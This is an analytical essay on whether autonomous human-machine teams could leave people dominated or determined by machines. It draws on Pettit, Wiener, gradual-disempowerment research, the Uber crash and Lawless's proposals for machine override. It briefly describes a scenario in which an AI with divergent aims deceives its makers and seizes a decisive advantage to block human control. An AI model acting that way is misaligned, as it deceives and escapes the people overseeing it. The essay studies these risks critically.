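# Could autonomous human-machine teams leave humanity dominated or determined by machines?

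## What human-machine teams are, and what domination and determination mean

An autonomous human-machine team consists of at least one person and one machine that work interdependently towards a shared goal, with the machine making some of the decisions itself. Partial versions are already common. *Trust in things* (Akiyoshi, 2022), a sociological review, lists semi-autonomous machines that diagnose disease, drive vehicles, fly aircraft, trade stocks and fight wars, "all with mixed results". It adds that the machines in such teams also make decisions on their own and instruct human workers. Some scholars fear that machines could in this way come to dominate or determine humanity's future. Others hold that close mutual dependence between people and machines protects people. Assessing either claim requires knowing what counts as a team and recognising that domination and determination are different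 conditions with different remedies.

### Teams, tools and automation

Definitions of a human-machine team vary little. *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust* requires at least one human and one AI agent, with a shared goal, distinct roles and some interdependence. In an autonomous team, the machine also makes some of the decisions. Funke, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Teamwork in human-machine teaming*, define autonomy as the ability to observe and act on the environment and to direct activity towards goals.

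Automation is narrower than autonomy. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, describe it as technology that does a well-defined, pre-programmed job and has no authority to choose the conditions under which it operates. An autonomous system can respond to situations that its designers did not foresee. *The Problem of Autonomy* (2020), a legal article, starts from the same distinction for vehicles. Lyons and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a pilot, who sets heading and altitude on an autopilot much as one picks a floor in a lift. The same pilot would probably recoil from a dangerous mission on which a drone replaced a trusted wingman. The pilot's life depends on a machine's decisions in both cases, but the autopilot performs a fixed function that the pilot can easily verify, while flying with the drone means giving up control and trusting that help will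 come when it matters.

Driving can illustrate the range from tools to machine-only systems. Cruise control is a tool. A system that steers and brakes while the driver watches and corrects it is supervised automation. Suppose the system drives a stretch of motorway alone, decides when to overtake, prompts the driver to take over before roadworks, and stops the car if the driver doesn't respond. Driver and system then form a team, since each has decisions to make and relies on the other to make theirs. A convoy of driverless lorries that adjust their spacing among themselves without human supervision is a machine-only system, which researchers call a multi-agent system.

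Lyons and colleagues concede that the line between automation and autonomy depends partly on the observer, because all such machines run on algorithms. They also point out that a machine can draw social responses without being autonomous, and can be autonomous without drawing them. People may respond strongly to a robotic baby seal that has no autonomy, while nobody may see a warehouse cart that chooses its own goals as a colleague. The cart matters more for questions about authority. Whether people experience a machine as a teammate is therefore a poor guide to what it decides.

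A machine can be autonomous and still depend on the people who build and deploy it. *The attachments of 'autonomous' vehicles* draws on the historian David Mindell, who considers full autonomy a myth and sees it as "human action removed in time". On this view, when the driver's seat is empty, one should look for the people working elsewhere in the system.

*Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) stresses that putting a person and an autonomous machine together does not make a team; the team emerges from the relation between person, machine and work situation. An Uber test car and its safety operator shared a goal but had little of that relation. In March 2018 the car, driving itself with the operator at the wheel, killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to the preliminary report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car's sensors registered the pedestrian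 about six seconds before impact, and its software determined 1.3 seconds before impact that emergency braking was needed. Uber had disabled emergency braking under computer control, to reduce erratic behaviour, and relied on the operator to intervene. It had not designed the system to alert the operator, who began to brake only after the impact. William Lawless, a professor of mathematics and psychology at Paine College in Georgia, found in a case study of the crash that the car and its operator were both independent, according to *Interdisciplinary approaches to the structure and performance of interdependent autonomous human machine teams* (2023), an editorial he wrote with three colleagues.

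### Interdependence and the transfer of authority

Interdependence means that each teammate's decisions and results depend on what the others do. As a result, a team's performance is not the sum of individual performances and cannot be divided into them, as the US National Academies noted in a 2021 report on human-AI teaming.

A small calculation, with invented figures, shows why. Let a driving system miss one hazard in 1,000 and an attentive driver one in 100. If their lapses were independent, one hazard in 100,000 would get past both. The driver's attention, however, depends on the system. The general rule is

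P(both miss) = P(system misses) × P(driver misses, given that the system misses).

A driver who has learnt to rely on the system may miss half of the hazards it misses, which raises the second factor from 0.01 to 0.5. One hazard in 2,000 then gets past both, fifty times as many as before. The system is no worse, and the driver would still catch 99 hazards in 100 when tested without it, so the problem can be found only by observing the two together.

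The machine's messages also affect whether people follow its advice. Lyons and colleagues report an experiment with drone route-planning software in which participants' compliance doubled once they saw the reason for a proposed route change. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often the software was right.

A transfer of authority passes a decision from a person to a machine, or back. In an automated car, the driver may start the transfer by pressing a button. The system may start it by alerting the driver to take the wheel, or by braking because the driver has not responded. Each transfer needs a rule about who may begin it, how much time the other party gets, and who is responsible during the transfer. Authority can also move without any such event, as when a driver stops looking at the road and so hands over decisions that the car's manual still assigns to the driver.

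Engineers describe a person's role by its relation to a decision loop. A person is in the loop when the machine waits for approval before it acts, on the loop when the machine acts while the person can watch and override it, and out of the loop when the machine acts and nobody can intervene. Usage varies, and the labels fit single decisions better than whole machines. Within a few minutes, a driver may be in the loop when the car proposes a lane change and waits for approval, on the loop when it adjusts its speed under the driver's supervision, and out of the loop when it brakes for a child faster than any driver could intervene. Being on the loop gives a person only as much control as the available time and information allow. The Uber operator was formally on the loop, but the software reached its decision 1.3 seconds before impact and did not alert the operator.

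A person's formal position in a human-machine team is weak evidence of control. A person has effective control of a machine's decision when they can understand it, refuse it and reverse it in time; otherwise their control is nominal. Meaningful human control, a related but stricter standard, also requires that the system respond to human reasons and that its actions trace back to a person who understands the system.

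### Domination and determination

The idea of domination comes from political philosophy. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argued that freedom is the absence of domination rather than the absence of interference. By his definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in certain choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the interfering party to take account of the interests and ideas of the people it affects.

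It follows that a slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at will. It also follows that some interference is not domination. In later work, Pettit describes someone who wants to drink less and gives a friend the key to the drinks cupboard, asking for it to be returned only at a day's notice. If the friend refuses to return the key tonight, the friend is interfering, but on terms that the drinker set and can change. A car that takes over from a sleeping driver might interfere in the same way, depending largely on whether the driver agreed to this and can later withdraw that agreement.

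For human-machine teams, domination means that people are subject to power, exercised by or through machines, that they cannot check or reverse. In Pettit's theory, only agents, whether persons or groups, can dominate; a landslide that blocks a road restricts people without dominating them. When software carries out the policy of a firm or a state, the firm or state is the dominator and the theory applies unchanged. Power that a machine exercises on its own account is domination in Pettit's sense only if the machine counts as an agent, which is contested. Goal-directed behaviour of the kind that Funke and colleagues describe may or may not be enough. The people affected do not have to settle this question, because in either case they need a way to check the power or undo its effects.

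Determination concerns where people's choices actually come from. Machines determine people when machine outputs in effect fix their options and choices, even though people formally remain in charge. Domination is instead about who has uncontrolled power over whom. Two hypothetical cases show the difference.

Suppose a courier leases a van with software that lets the leasing company immobilise it at any moment. The contract gives the courier no right to reasons or to an appeal. In three years the company has never used this power, and the courier chooses every route and every working hour. The courier is dominated but not determined. An observer who counted decisions would find that the courier makes nearly all of them, but would miss that the courier never complains about the lease because the company could immobilise the van.

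The members of a rural bus cooperative own the software that draws up their timetable. They can amend or reject any timetable at a monthly meeting, they keep the old ones, and nobody would suffer for objecting. For years they have adopted every timetable unread, because checking one takes an evening. The software therefore determines where and when the buses run, but nobody dominates the members, because they could take back control at the next meeting.

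A right of appeal would help the courier but not the cooperative, whose members need time and a reason to check the software's proposals. The cooperative's position can also get worse. If the members forget how to draw up a timetable, or the software comes to depend on a supplier who will not explain it, their right to reject proposals becomes nominal, and whoever controls the software gains power over them. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* cites a similar warning from the essayist Gaspard Koenig, who fears that systems that make people lazy could put an end to the responsible human who can challenge the machine.

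### The programme of Lawless, Mittu and Sofge

Much of the work that uses the term "autonomous human-machine teams" comes from a research programme that Lawless runs with Ranjeev Mittu and Donald Sofge of the US Naval Research Laboratory. Mittu heads the laboratory's information and decision sciences branch, and Sofge, a roboticist, leads its work on distributed autonomous systems. Lawless came to the subject by studying organisational failure. According to the biographies in Lawless, Mittu and colleagues (2024), in *Interdependent Human-Machine Teams*, his doctoral research examined why large organisations with world-class scientists and engineers make tragic mistakes, and he then became a founding member of the citizens' advisory board at the Savannah River nuclear site.

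The programme grew through symposia of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence at Stanford. *Reports on the 2015 AAAI Spring Symposium Series*, by Agarwal, Andrist and colleagues, records the March 2015 symposium, "Foundations of Autonomy and Its (Cyber) Threats: From Individuals to Interdependence". *Reports of the AAAI 2016 Spring Symposium Series* records the next, held in March 2016, "AI and the Mitigation of Human Error: Anomalies, Team Metrics and Thermodynamics". Its organisers wrote in *Introduction to the Symposium on AI and the Mitigation of Human Error* (2016) that they wanted to discover whether AI should intercede in human affairs when, for example, a team has gone awry. Lawless, Mittu, Sofge and Stephen Russell edited the book that came out of the two meetings, *Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence: A Threat or Savior?* (2017). Despite the alarming title,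 its stated purpose was largely practical: to help society reduce human error in the use of aircraft, trains and cars.

Lawless, Sofge and Lofaro (2023) edited a later collection in the journal *Frontiers in Physics*. Its call for papers openly raised the question of how much authority a machine in an interdependent team should have to override its human counterparts if an operator, human or machine, becomes incapacitated or dysfunctional. It also covered whether the governance of such teams could promote democracy and confidence, and how society might advance or reject the science of autonomy.

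The editorial introduces fifteen articles, some of which address the call more closely than others. Tony Gillespie examines trust when decisions transfer between humans and machines, and models the team as a hierarchy of responsibilities. Tom McDermott and Dennis Folds include transfer-of-authority language in an information model for military teams. Several others deal with metrics, path planning and interfaces. The editors do not describe any of the articles as a study of democratic governance, though Akiyoshi's comes close by considering how social problems enter the civic sphere.

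The warnings about humanity in the programme's writings come from other people. Lawless (2022), in *Interdependent Autonomous Human–Machine Systems*, reports that the editors of the *New York Times* warned of a threat to humanity from errant autonomous weapons. Lawless and Moskowitz (2025), in *An Entropy Approach to Interdependent Human–Machine Teams*, quote the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors on an "irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Lawless and Moskowitz reply that interdependence among self-organising humans is a resource against such threats. Their reply rests on Lawless's unfinished theory of why interdependent teams perform well. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a survey of the field, records his observation that designers of these teams still lack a formal mathematical foundation. The survey also faults existing studies for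 relying on static task boundaries, a serious gap when the issue is how authority moves across those boundaries.

The call's question about override concerns power inside the team, but people outside it usually decide what the team is for. Lyons and colleagues expect such teams to take their strategic objectives from a parent organisation, such as a military service, and think it may be inappropriate to expect a team to evaluate goals broadly. Uber's decision about the emergency brake also came from outside the team, before the operator sat down. Assessing any autonomous human-machine team therefore means asking both whether authority passes to the machine, in practice as well as on paper, and who sets the terms on which it passes.

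## The case that machines could come to dominate or determine humanity's future

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), published an early and influential version of this concern in *Science* in May 1960. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) entirely rejected the view, then common, that nothing could come out of a machine that someone had not put into it, and that people could therefore step in and change its course whenever they liked.

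Wiener's argument was mainly about time. On a limited range of tasks, machines act faster than people, who may work out how a machine reached its result only long after it has finished, when criticism comes too late to matter. His example was a car that hits a wall before the driver can stop it. Similarly, a bottle factory run for maximum output might bankrupt its owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

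Wiener thought that being able to stop a machine is not enough, because an operator with a working off switch may not know when to use it. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because they give him no information about his body's position. Wiener also saw a conflict between wanting machines to be intelligent and wanting them to be obedient. Roman slaveholders wanted both from their slaves, he wrote, and a clever Greek slave must often have "dominated the actions of his master". He thought that more capable machines would bring closer the machine dominance that the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler had foreseen. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) recounts that Wiener considered the machines of 1960 more dangerous than those of Butler's day because they had some capacity for thought and communication.

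Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, replied in *Science* that September. Wiener's main evidence was a checkers program that could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play, and Samuel had written IBM's checkers program. In an excerpt from his reply in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he insisted that a machine "does not possess a will" and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer laid down. He did not change his mind. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and he later wrote in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* of Wiener's "obsession with the dangers of automation".

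Samuel's reply counters the claim that the machine itself is the master, because a device that merely carries out someone else's intentions is not an agent in Pettit's sense. But it leaves the programmer, or the programmer's employer, as the master. If a bank's software refuses loans under rules that applicants can neither see nor contest, the applicants are still under the power of the programmer or the bank.

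The reply does not address the worry that machines could determine humanity's future. Even if everything in a machine's output follows from what people put in, they may not know what that output will be, just as nobody knew most of the theorems of geometry before someone proved them from the axioms. Wiener's bottle factory did exactly what its owner had asked, but control depends on whether a person knows what follows from the instructions in time to object, wherever the machine's intentions came from.

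Wiener's case did not depend on wilful machines either. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, he described the danger as "essentially intellectual laziness". The introduction to *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, an essay by the psychologist Steven Pinker, quotes Wiener as locating the danger in "what man makes of" the machine.

### From speed to irreversibility

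The strongest form of the argument builds on Wiener's point about speed. Machines make decisions faster than people can review them, so human review becomes nominal. People who no longer make decisions lose the skill of making them, and organisations that keep real review fall behind those that drop it. By the time anyone wants to undo the change, it is very hard to do so.

Speed matters only if decisions take effect before a person can check them. A machine that drafts a thousand letters overnight and leaves them in a tray to be signed is fast, but people still decide when the letters go out.

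As a machine makes more decisions, a human reviewer can check a smaller share of them. Suppose a reviewer needs 30 seconds to check a decision, and so checks 120 an hour. She sees 20% of the decisions if the machine makes 600 an hour, but only 2% if it makes 6,000. Checking all 6,000 would take 50 reviewers, or one reviewer who spent 0.6 seconds on each. The argument holds only if the organisation is unwilling to pay for 50 reviewers and the decisions need to be checked individually.

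Suppose a machine makes 6,000 decisions an hour and 1% of them, or 60, are wrong. A reviewer who checks a random 2% catches about one of these errors and misses about 59. Over a 40-hour week, she checks 4,800 decisions and finds about 48 errors, which is enough to tell a 1% error rate from a 2% one and to have the machine corrected or withdrawn. She can no longer control each decision, but she can still control the system that makes them. That is reasonable for parcel routing, where a mistake delays a parcel by a day, but bad for choosing a weapon's targets. Her control over the system also depends on who draws the sample, because a machine that selects the cases she sees also limits which of its mistakes she can find.

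Review becomes nominal when the reviewer approves decisions without really examining them. A quota of 6,000 decisions an hour guarantees this. It can also happen at 60 an hour if the machine is usually right and disagreeing takes more effort than agreeing. Experiments on automation bias can measure how often it does. Once review is nominal, machine outputs determine the results in that organisation, whether or not the rest of the chain follows.

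People lose skills they stop practising. Airlines have pilots practise manual flying in simulators for this reason, but someone has to pay for people to practise work that a machine normally does. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) adds that the loss can begin before a machine takes over the work. If workers and employers expect software to do a job within a few years, they have less reason to invest in learning or teaching that job, and the resulting shortage of skilled people becomes a reason to adopt the software.

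The claim about competition holds only if review costs more than it saves and no rule binds all the competitors. If 50 reviewers prevent losses greater than their wages, the firm that employs them does better than rivals that don't. Regulators can also remove the competitive disadvantage of being careful. Aviation rules require two pilots on large airliners, so no airline can undercut the others by flying with one. The claim is strongest for military use because states have no regulator above them.

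Finally, it becomes hard to stop using a machine when people would need longer to relearn its work than they can manage without it. Suppose a hospital group needs a year to train schedulers but can run for only three days without its scheduling software. It keeps the legal right to drop the software but cannot use that right. Retraining takes longer as staff lose their skills, and the group can run for less time without the software as it grows more dependent on it.

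The argument's six steps are not independent, since high volume makes nominal review more likely and nominal review speeds up the loss of skill. The probability that all six hold could therefore be well above the product of their separate probabilities. If each step had an 80% chance of holding, to use an invented figure, that product would be 0.8⁶, or about 26%. The later steps turn a local problem into a claim about humanity's future by explaining why nominal control would spread and why it would last.

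### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to whole societies. They attribute how well economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly to deliberate control through votes, strikes and consumer choice. They give more weight to these systems' constant need for people to work, think, fight and pay taxes, which has kept the systems from neglecting them entirely. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour's share has stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI replaces most labour, money stops flowing mainly to workers, who can then spend less and gain less by striking.

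The same reasoning applies to the state. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has reason to educate and listen to them. Rentier states, which are funded by oil or similar revenues, have less reason, and Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI profits to have a similar effect. Governments also rely on soldiers and police officers who can refuse orders, and automated forces would weaken that check. In culture, harmful ideas have tended to disappear along with the communities they ruined. Ideas that AI systems produce and spread among themselves would not face that limit.

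Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems may not check one another, because a remedy in one can weaken another. Suppose a state taxes AI firms and pays everyone an income. People keep their purchasing power, but they now depend on the state for it, while the state depends less on them. Citizens could become richer but also more dominated, in Pettit's sense.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people would lose influence over the economy while staying rich, from absolute disempowerment, in which they would become unable to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment is harder to notice because output and public services may improve throughout. In their simplified model, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising pay would not count against the argument. This makes the argument hard to test with familiar statistics,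 and Kulveit and colleagues propose others, including AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make.

They regard the outcome as an existential catastrophe, a term that covers both human extinction and any permanent loss of humanity's potential. Their case is theoretical and depends on AI replacing people in nearly all cognitive work, whereas earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into others. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique, points out that such scenarios rely, openly or tacitly, on uninterrupted technological progress. A long interruption would give institutions time to adapt.

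The comparison with rentier states is also imperfect. Norway draws large revenues from oil and remains a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions came first, and many countries that adopt AI also have such institutions. However, Norway still needs its citizens to work and pay tax. Nobody has yet observed a democracy whose government needed neither, so the history of oil states cannot show whether democracy would survive under those conditions.

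*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a less smooth path, in which small disruptions weaken society's resilience until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. It classifies the risk as unintentional and caused by many agents, so testing one AI system before release is unlikely to reveal it.

Other warnings concern a faster process. Lawless and Moskowitz quote one from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors published in *Science* in 2024. Kulveit and colleagues contrast their own gradual scenario with abrupt ones, in which a system whose aims differ from those of its makers suddenly acts to secure a decisive advantage, perhaps after a period of deception. This would be domination by machines themselves, if such a system counts as an agent. It would also be irreversible for a different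 reason. The system would prevent people from regaining control, whereas in the gradual scenario they could not do so without unacceptable losses. The abrupt scenario needs stronger evidence, because it requires a machine with aims of its own and the means to defend them.

### Lost autonomy as an existential risk

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, argues that people could lose their autonomy even to a machine that served them well. He imagines that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of human tasks independently, acts in humanity's best interests and decides better than people do. People therefore let it choose their meals, jobs, partners and votes, and over time they lose the ability to choose for themselves. Krook compares this to placing the whole human race under a conservatorship, in which a guardian decides for someone who cannot look after their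 own interests.

Krook understands autonomy as the capacity to determine the course of one's own life. He thinks no reward can make up for losing it, so he considers its loss an existential risk even if everyone survives in comfort. He recalls American slaveholders who claimed their slaves were happy, and answers that people without freedom cannot be truly happy. This psychological claim is hard to prove, but he does not need it, because under Pettit's account a slave is unfree regardless of how the slave feels.

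Two of Krook's assumptions are in tension. He holds that nothing can compensate for lost autonomy, and also that it becomes illogical for people to decide for themselves once AGI decides better. But anyone who valued autonomy that highly would have good reason to accept worse results to keep it. The argument can still hold if people give up autonomy a little at a time, each time for a convenience that seems worth it, and never consider the total loss. Krook suggests this when he remarks that people are all too eager to trade liberty for convenience.

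In a conservatorship, a court appoints the human conservator and can remove them. People under a benevolent AGI would be dominated unless they could remove it and manage without it. Krook thinks they could not, because their skills would have decayed and institutions would come to favour the machine's decisions and resist human ones. If he is wrong about that, people would have delegated a great deal to the machine without being dominated by it.

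### How experts rate the risk

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Each expert rated only those of the 24 risks that fell within their expertise. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the following five years. The top level, catastrophic, covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy.

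Three of the risks are closely related to domination. The table gives the panel's mean probability of catastrophic harm by 2030, first if organisations and governments carry on as they are, and then if they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

| Risk | Existing practices continue | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI concentrates power in certain groups | 18% | 11% |
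| AI acts in conflict with human goals or values | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition leads to the release of unsafe systems | 17% | 7% |

The fall in the last row may mean experts think people can restrain competition. But Saeri and colleagues caution that higher-rated risks also have more room to fall.

The risk category closest to machines determining humanity's future is loss of human agency and autonomy. It was not among the five risks the panel rated most severe or the five that experts most often named as a top concern, though some participants took it very seriously. One expected society to depend so heavily on millions of interacting AI agents that people could not "just turn it off". Another, citing gradual disempowerment, put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, or 5% with mitigations.

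These percentages don't measure the probability that machines will come to dominate or determine humanity's future. A loss of $100 billion would count as catastrophic, and a process that takes decades might have little visible effect by 2030. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people may find it easier to picture a security disaster than a gradual social change, which could lower the ratings for gradual change. Other biases probably raise the ratings. Experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than their colleagues, and specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do.

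The panel also judged users and the wider public to be the most vulnerable, but assigned most of the responsibility for acting to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The most vulnerable people would therefore depend on decisions made by others.

Elon University's *Credited Responses* (2023) reports a canvass that the university and the Pew Research Center conducted in summer 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. They asked internet experts and "highly engaged netizens" whether, by 2035, designers would design AI-powered systems to let people easily control most technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. Of those who answered, 56% said no and 44% said yes. These percentages describe only the respondents, because a canvass is not a random sample. The question was about easy control, so someone who expected control to be possible but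 laborious could answer no, but the 44% also includes people who merely hoped for such designs.

In a written answer, Jamais Cascio of the Institute for the Future said he thought the most common situation in 2035 would be people wrongly believing that they are in control. They would choose freely among the options offered, but the systems would have left out any that seemed obviously wrong or were hard to put into code. This matches the earlier definition of determination almost exactly. Cascio thought the harm could be minor if people knew they could still choose something "off-menu". Paul Jones, an emeritus professor of information science, doubted that they would bother, since people can already override search engines' default settings but mostly don't.

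### Missing wills and off switches

Some experts in the Delphi study repeated Samuel's objection that machines have no goals of their own. The objection has some force against the abrupt scenario, but less than it had in 1960. A chess program has no will in any ordinary sense, yet it blocks its opponent's plans, and a system that blocked human intervention in the same way would be dangerous whether or not it had a will. Samuel also assumed that a programmer specifies the machine's intentions in advance, but developers now train many AI systems on data and cannot fully predict the result.

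In the gradual scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, firms adopt AI for profit, states adopt it to keep up with rivals, and individuals adopt it because it is useful or pleasant. All the motives are human, so the scenario does not require machines to have a will of their own or anyone to intend the result.

The other common objection is that people can always take authority back. They usually have the formal power to do so, since owners can switch machines off and legislatures can ban them. But firms and governments decide separately, and one that acts alone loses benefits that its rivals keep. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from AI to use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, which would make a joint decision to take authority back less likely.

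They go too far, however, in predicting that those who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement will eventually be displaced. Competing states have given up profitable technologies together before. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, although whole industries relied on them. That was easier because manufacturers could develop substitutes within a few years. Taking decisions back from machines requires trained people, and once that workforce has gone, it takes years to rebuild. People can therefore take authority back most easily while they still do much of the work themselves, but at that stage few organisations will see much reason to pay to preserve that ability.

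## The case for interdependent teams in which a machine may overrule a person

William Lawless thinks safety comes from partners who depend on each other and can stop each other, and that it matters less which of them is human. He also thinks a machine in such a team should sometimes take control from a person who is failing. Another response to the danger of losing authority to machines is to leave as many decisions as possible with people.

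### Rival powers inside a team

Lawless set out this position in *Interdependent Autonomous Human–Machine Systems*, partly to answer a 2019 *New York Times* editorial. The editors wanted people to keep making the life-and-death decisions in combat. They also feared that enemies could hack AI systems or seize control of them (Lawless, 2020, *Quantum-Like Interdependence Theory Advances Autonomous Human–Machine Teams (A-HMTs)*).

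Lawless replies that free societies already handle dangerous powers by setting them against one another. Courts reach just decisions by hearing equally competent lawyers argue opposite sides. James Madison, who took the idea of checks and balances from Montesquieu, wanted ambition to counteract ambition. Lawless calls this relation interdependence and sees no reason to exclude machines from it. A machine could act against a copilot who intends to crash the plane, a distracted train driver or a negligent ship's crew.

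Lawless leaves out the other half of Madison's argument. In the same essay, *Federalist* No. 51, Madison wrote that each department of government should have "a will of its own". A court that took all its information and opinions from the president could not check the president, however much power it had. Rivals therefore need separate judgement as well as power over each other.

Constitutional checks also work in more than one direction. The US president can veto a bill, and Congress can override the veto. If a machine can overrule a pilot but the pilot can never overrule the machine, the machine is the pilot's superior rather than a rival. Lawless leaves for future research how far each should be able to override the other. That largely determines whether his proposal would protect people from domination or expose them to it.

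### When the machine takes over

Lawless's simplest case is the fighter pilot who blacks out. A tight turn at high speed can drain the blood from a pilot's head, and some fighters can then take control and fly themselves to safety. The system on the US Air Force's F-16s does this when it predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. An unconscious pilot makes no decisions, so the machine isn't overruling anyone. The pilot knows about the system beforehand and takes the controls back on waking. The arrangement resembles the one made by Pettit's drinker, who hands over the key to the cupboard on terms he has chosen.

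The Germanwings crash is a harder case because the plane would have had to overrule a conscious person who was acting deliberately. In March 2015, a copilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the airliner into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. Lawless argues that the plane should have been able to take control and save its passengers. Few passengers would object to that, and their lives mattered more than the copilot's authority.

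The crash shows the need for a check that one person cannot shut out. Airlines had reinforced their cockpit doors against hijackers, and the locked door kept out the captain, who was the human check. The missing check did not have to be a machine, however. After the crash, many airlines required two people in the cockpit at all times.

A machine would have difficulty detecting malice, because a well-meaning pilot also dives steeply when the cabin loses pressure. It is easier to build a machine that stops the plane from flying into terrain, whoever is at the controls and whatever their reason. Even this machine would need to allow exceptions. In 2009 an airline captain deliberately landed his plane on the Hudson River after its engines failed, and everyone survived.

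Mistaken takeovers can also kill people. In 2018 and 2019, software on two Boeing 737 Max airliners repeatedly pushed the nose down because of faulty readings from a single sensor. The pilots could not regain control, and 346 people died. Lawless (2019), in *The Interdependence of Autonomous Human-Machine Teams*, cites these accidents as an example of the errors that follow when an organisation acts on a single view. They also show a risk in his own proposal, because the software could overrule the pilots but had no second source to check its data against.

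Because pilots so rarely try to crash, a machine that can overrule them must either make very few mistaken takeovers or ensure that those takeovers are nearly harmless. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pilot tries to crash on one flight in 10 million, and that the machine stops nearly every attempt but takes over by mistake on one flight in a million. Over 100 million flights, it would stop about 10 deliberate crashes and make 100 mistaken takeovers. If more than about one in ten of those mistakes destroyed the aircraft, the machine would cause more crashes than it prevented.

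Lawless would also let a machine overrule people who are neither incapacitated nor malicious. In 2001 the commander of the submarine USS Greeneville, with distinguished visitors aboard, ordered a rapid ascent. The submarine struck and sank a Japanese vessel, the Ehime Maru, killing nine people. The commander was awake and meant no harm, but his judgement was wrong. Lawless comments that a machine can be trained to prevent operators from carrying out a decision that threatens human life. Disputes over judgement are far more common than blackouts or suicidal pilots, and someone has to settle them before the outcome is known.

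Milder powers may be enough for such cases. Lawless (2022), in *Toward a Physics of Interdependence for Autonomous Human-Machine Systems*, wants machines to voice reservations about a team's decisions, warn people when emotion is distorting their view and slow down hasty choices. These powers leave the final decision with a person. Britain's House of Lords is similarly limited, since it can delay most bills but not block them for good.

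All of Lawless's cases concern machines that would prevent deaths, whereas the editors objected to machines that choose to kill. A person can consistently support letting a fighter jet pull itself out of a dive and oppose letting it select targets. His reply is therefore a good argument against a general rule that people must always make the final decision, but it does little to answer the editorial's narrower claim about combat.

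### The Uber crash, second by second

Lawless's main example of a failed human-machine team is the fatal Uber crash in Tempe. The timeline below follows Lawless's summary of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report and mentions lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s before impact | Radar detects the pedestrian, who is walking a bicycle |
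| 5.2 s before | Lidar detects her, and the software classes her as an unknown, static object |
| 4.2 s before | The software changes this to a static vehicle and predicts that the car will miss it |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s before | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 s before | The software classes her as a static bicycle, again with a predicted miss |
| 1.5 s before | It returns to an unknown, static object and a predicted miss |
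| 1.2 s before | It identifies a bicycle and an unavoidable hazard, and a one-second pause begins |
| 0.2 s before | The pause ends and an alert sounds |
| 0.02 s before | The operator takes control |
| 0.7 s after | The operator brakes |

Each time the software reclassified the object, it discarded the object's tracking history, so it could not predict the pedestrian's path. It also did not predict a path for any pedestrian outside a crossing. Uber had added the one-second pause so that the car would not react to false alarms. When the pause ended, the car could no longer avoid the collision without braking harder than its design allowed, and the system sounded the alert.

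The operator was looking at her phone. The car's display had not prompted her for input in almost 20 minutes, which probably made her complacent. Uber had also disconnected the Volvo's own safety systems, partly because their radar operated on the same frequency as Uber's.

Lawless gives different timings elsewhere. His 2019 and 2020 papers give the same figures for the car as the NTSB's preliminary report, with detection 6 seconds before impact and the decision to brake 1.3 seconds before. They add that the operator saw the pedestrian one second before impact and braked one second after it. *Interdependent Autonomous Human–Machine Systems* states that the car detected the pedestrian five seconds before the operator did, which fits those figures.

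The two versions differ by a few tenths of a second, but the more important difference is in what went wrong. In the earlier version, the machine reached the right decision, but people had disabled its brakes. In the later one, the software failed to identify the pedestrian correctly for more than four seconds, then waited another second because it was designed to.

Lawless concludes that the lack of interdependence between car and operator caused the crash. The car did not share what it had detected, and it did not stop safely when the operator was inattentive.

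A simple calculation supports him on the value of a warning. Assume that the car was travelling at the system's maximum of 45 miles per hour, or about 20 metres per second, that the operator takes 1.5 seconds to react, and that the car then slows by 7 metres per second every second. The operator would need about 59 metres to stop. A warning 5.6 seconds before impact would have come when the car was 112 metres from the pedestrian, leaving ample room. A warning at 2.6 seconds would have come at 52 metres, and the car would have hit the pedestrian at about half its original speed. A warning at 1.2 seconds would have left the operator no time to brake.

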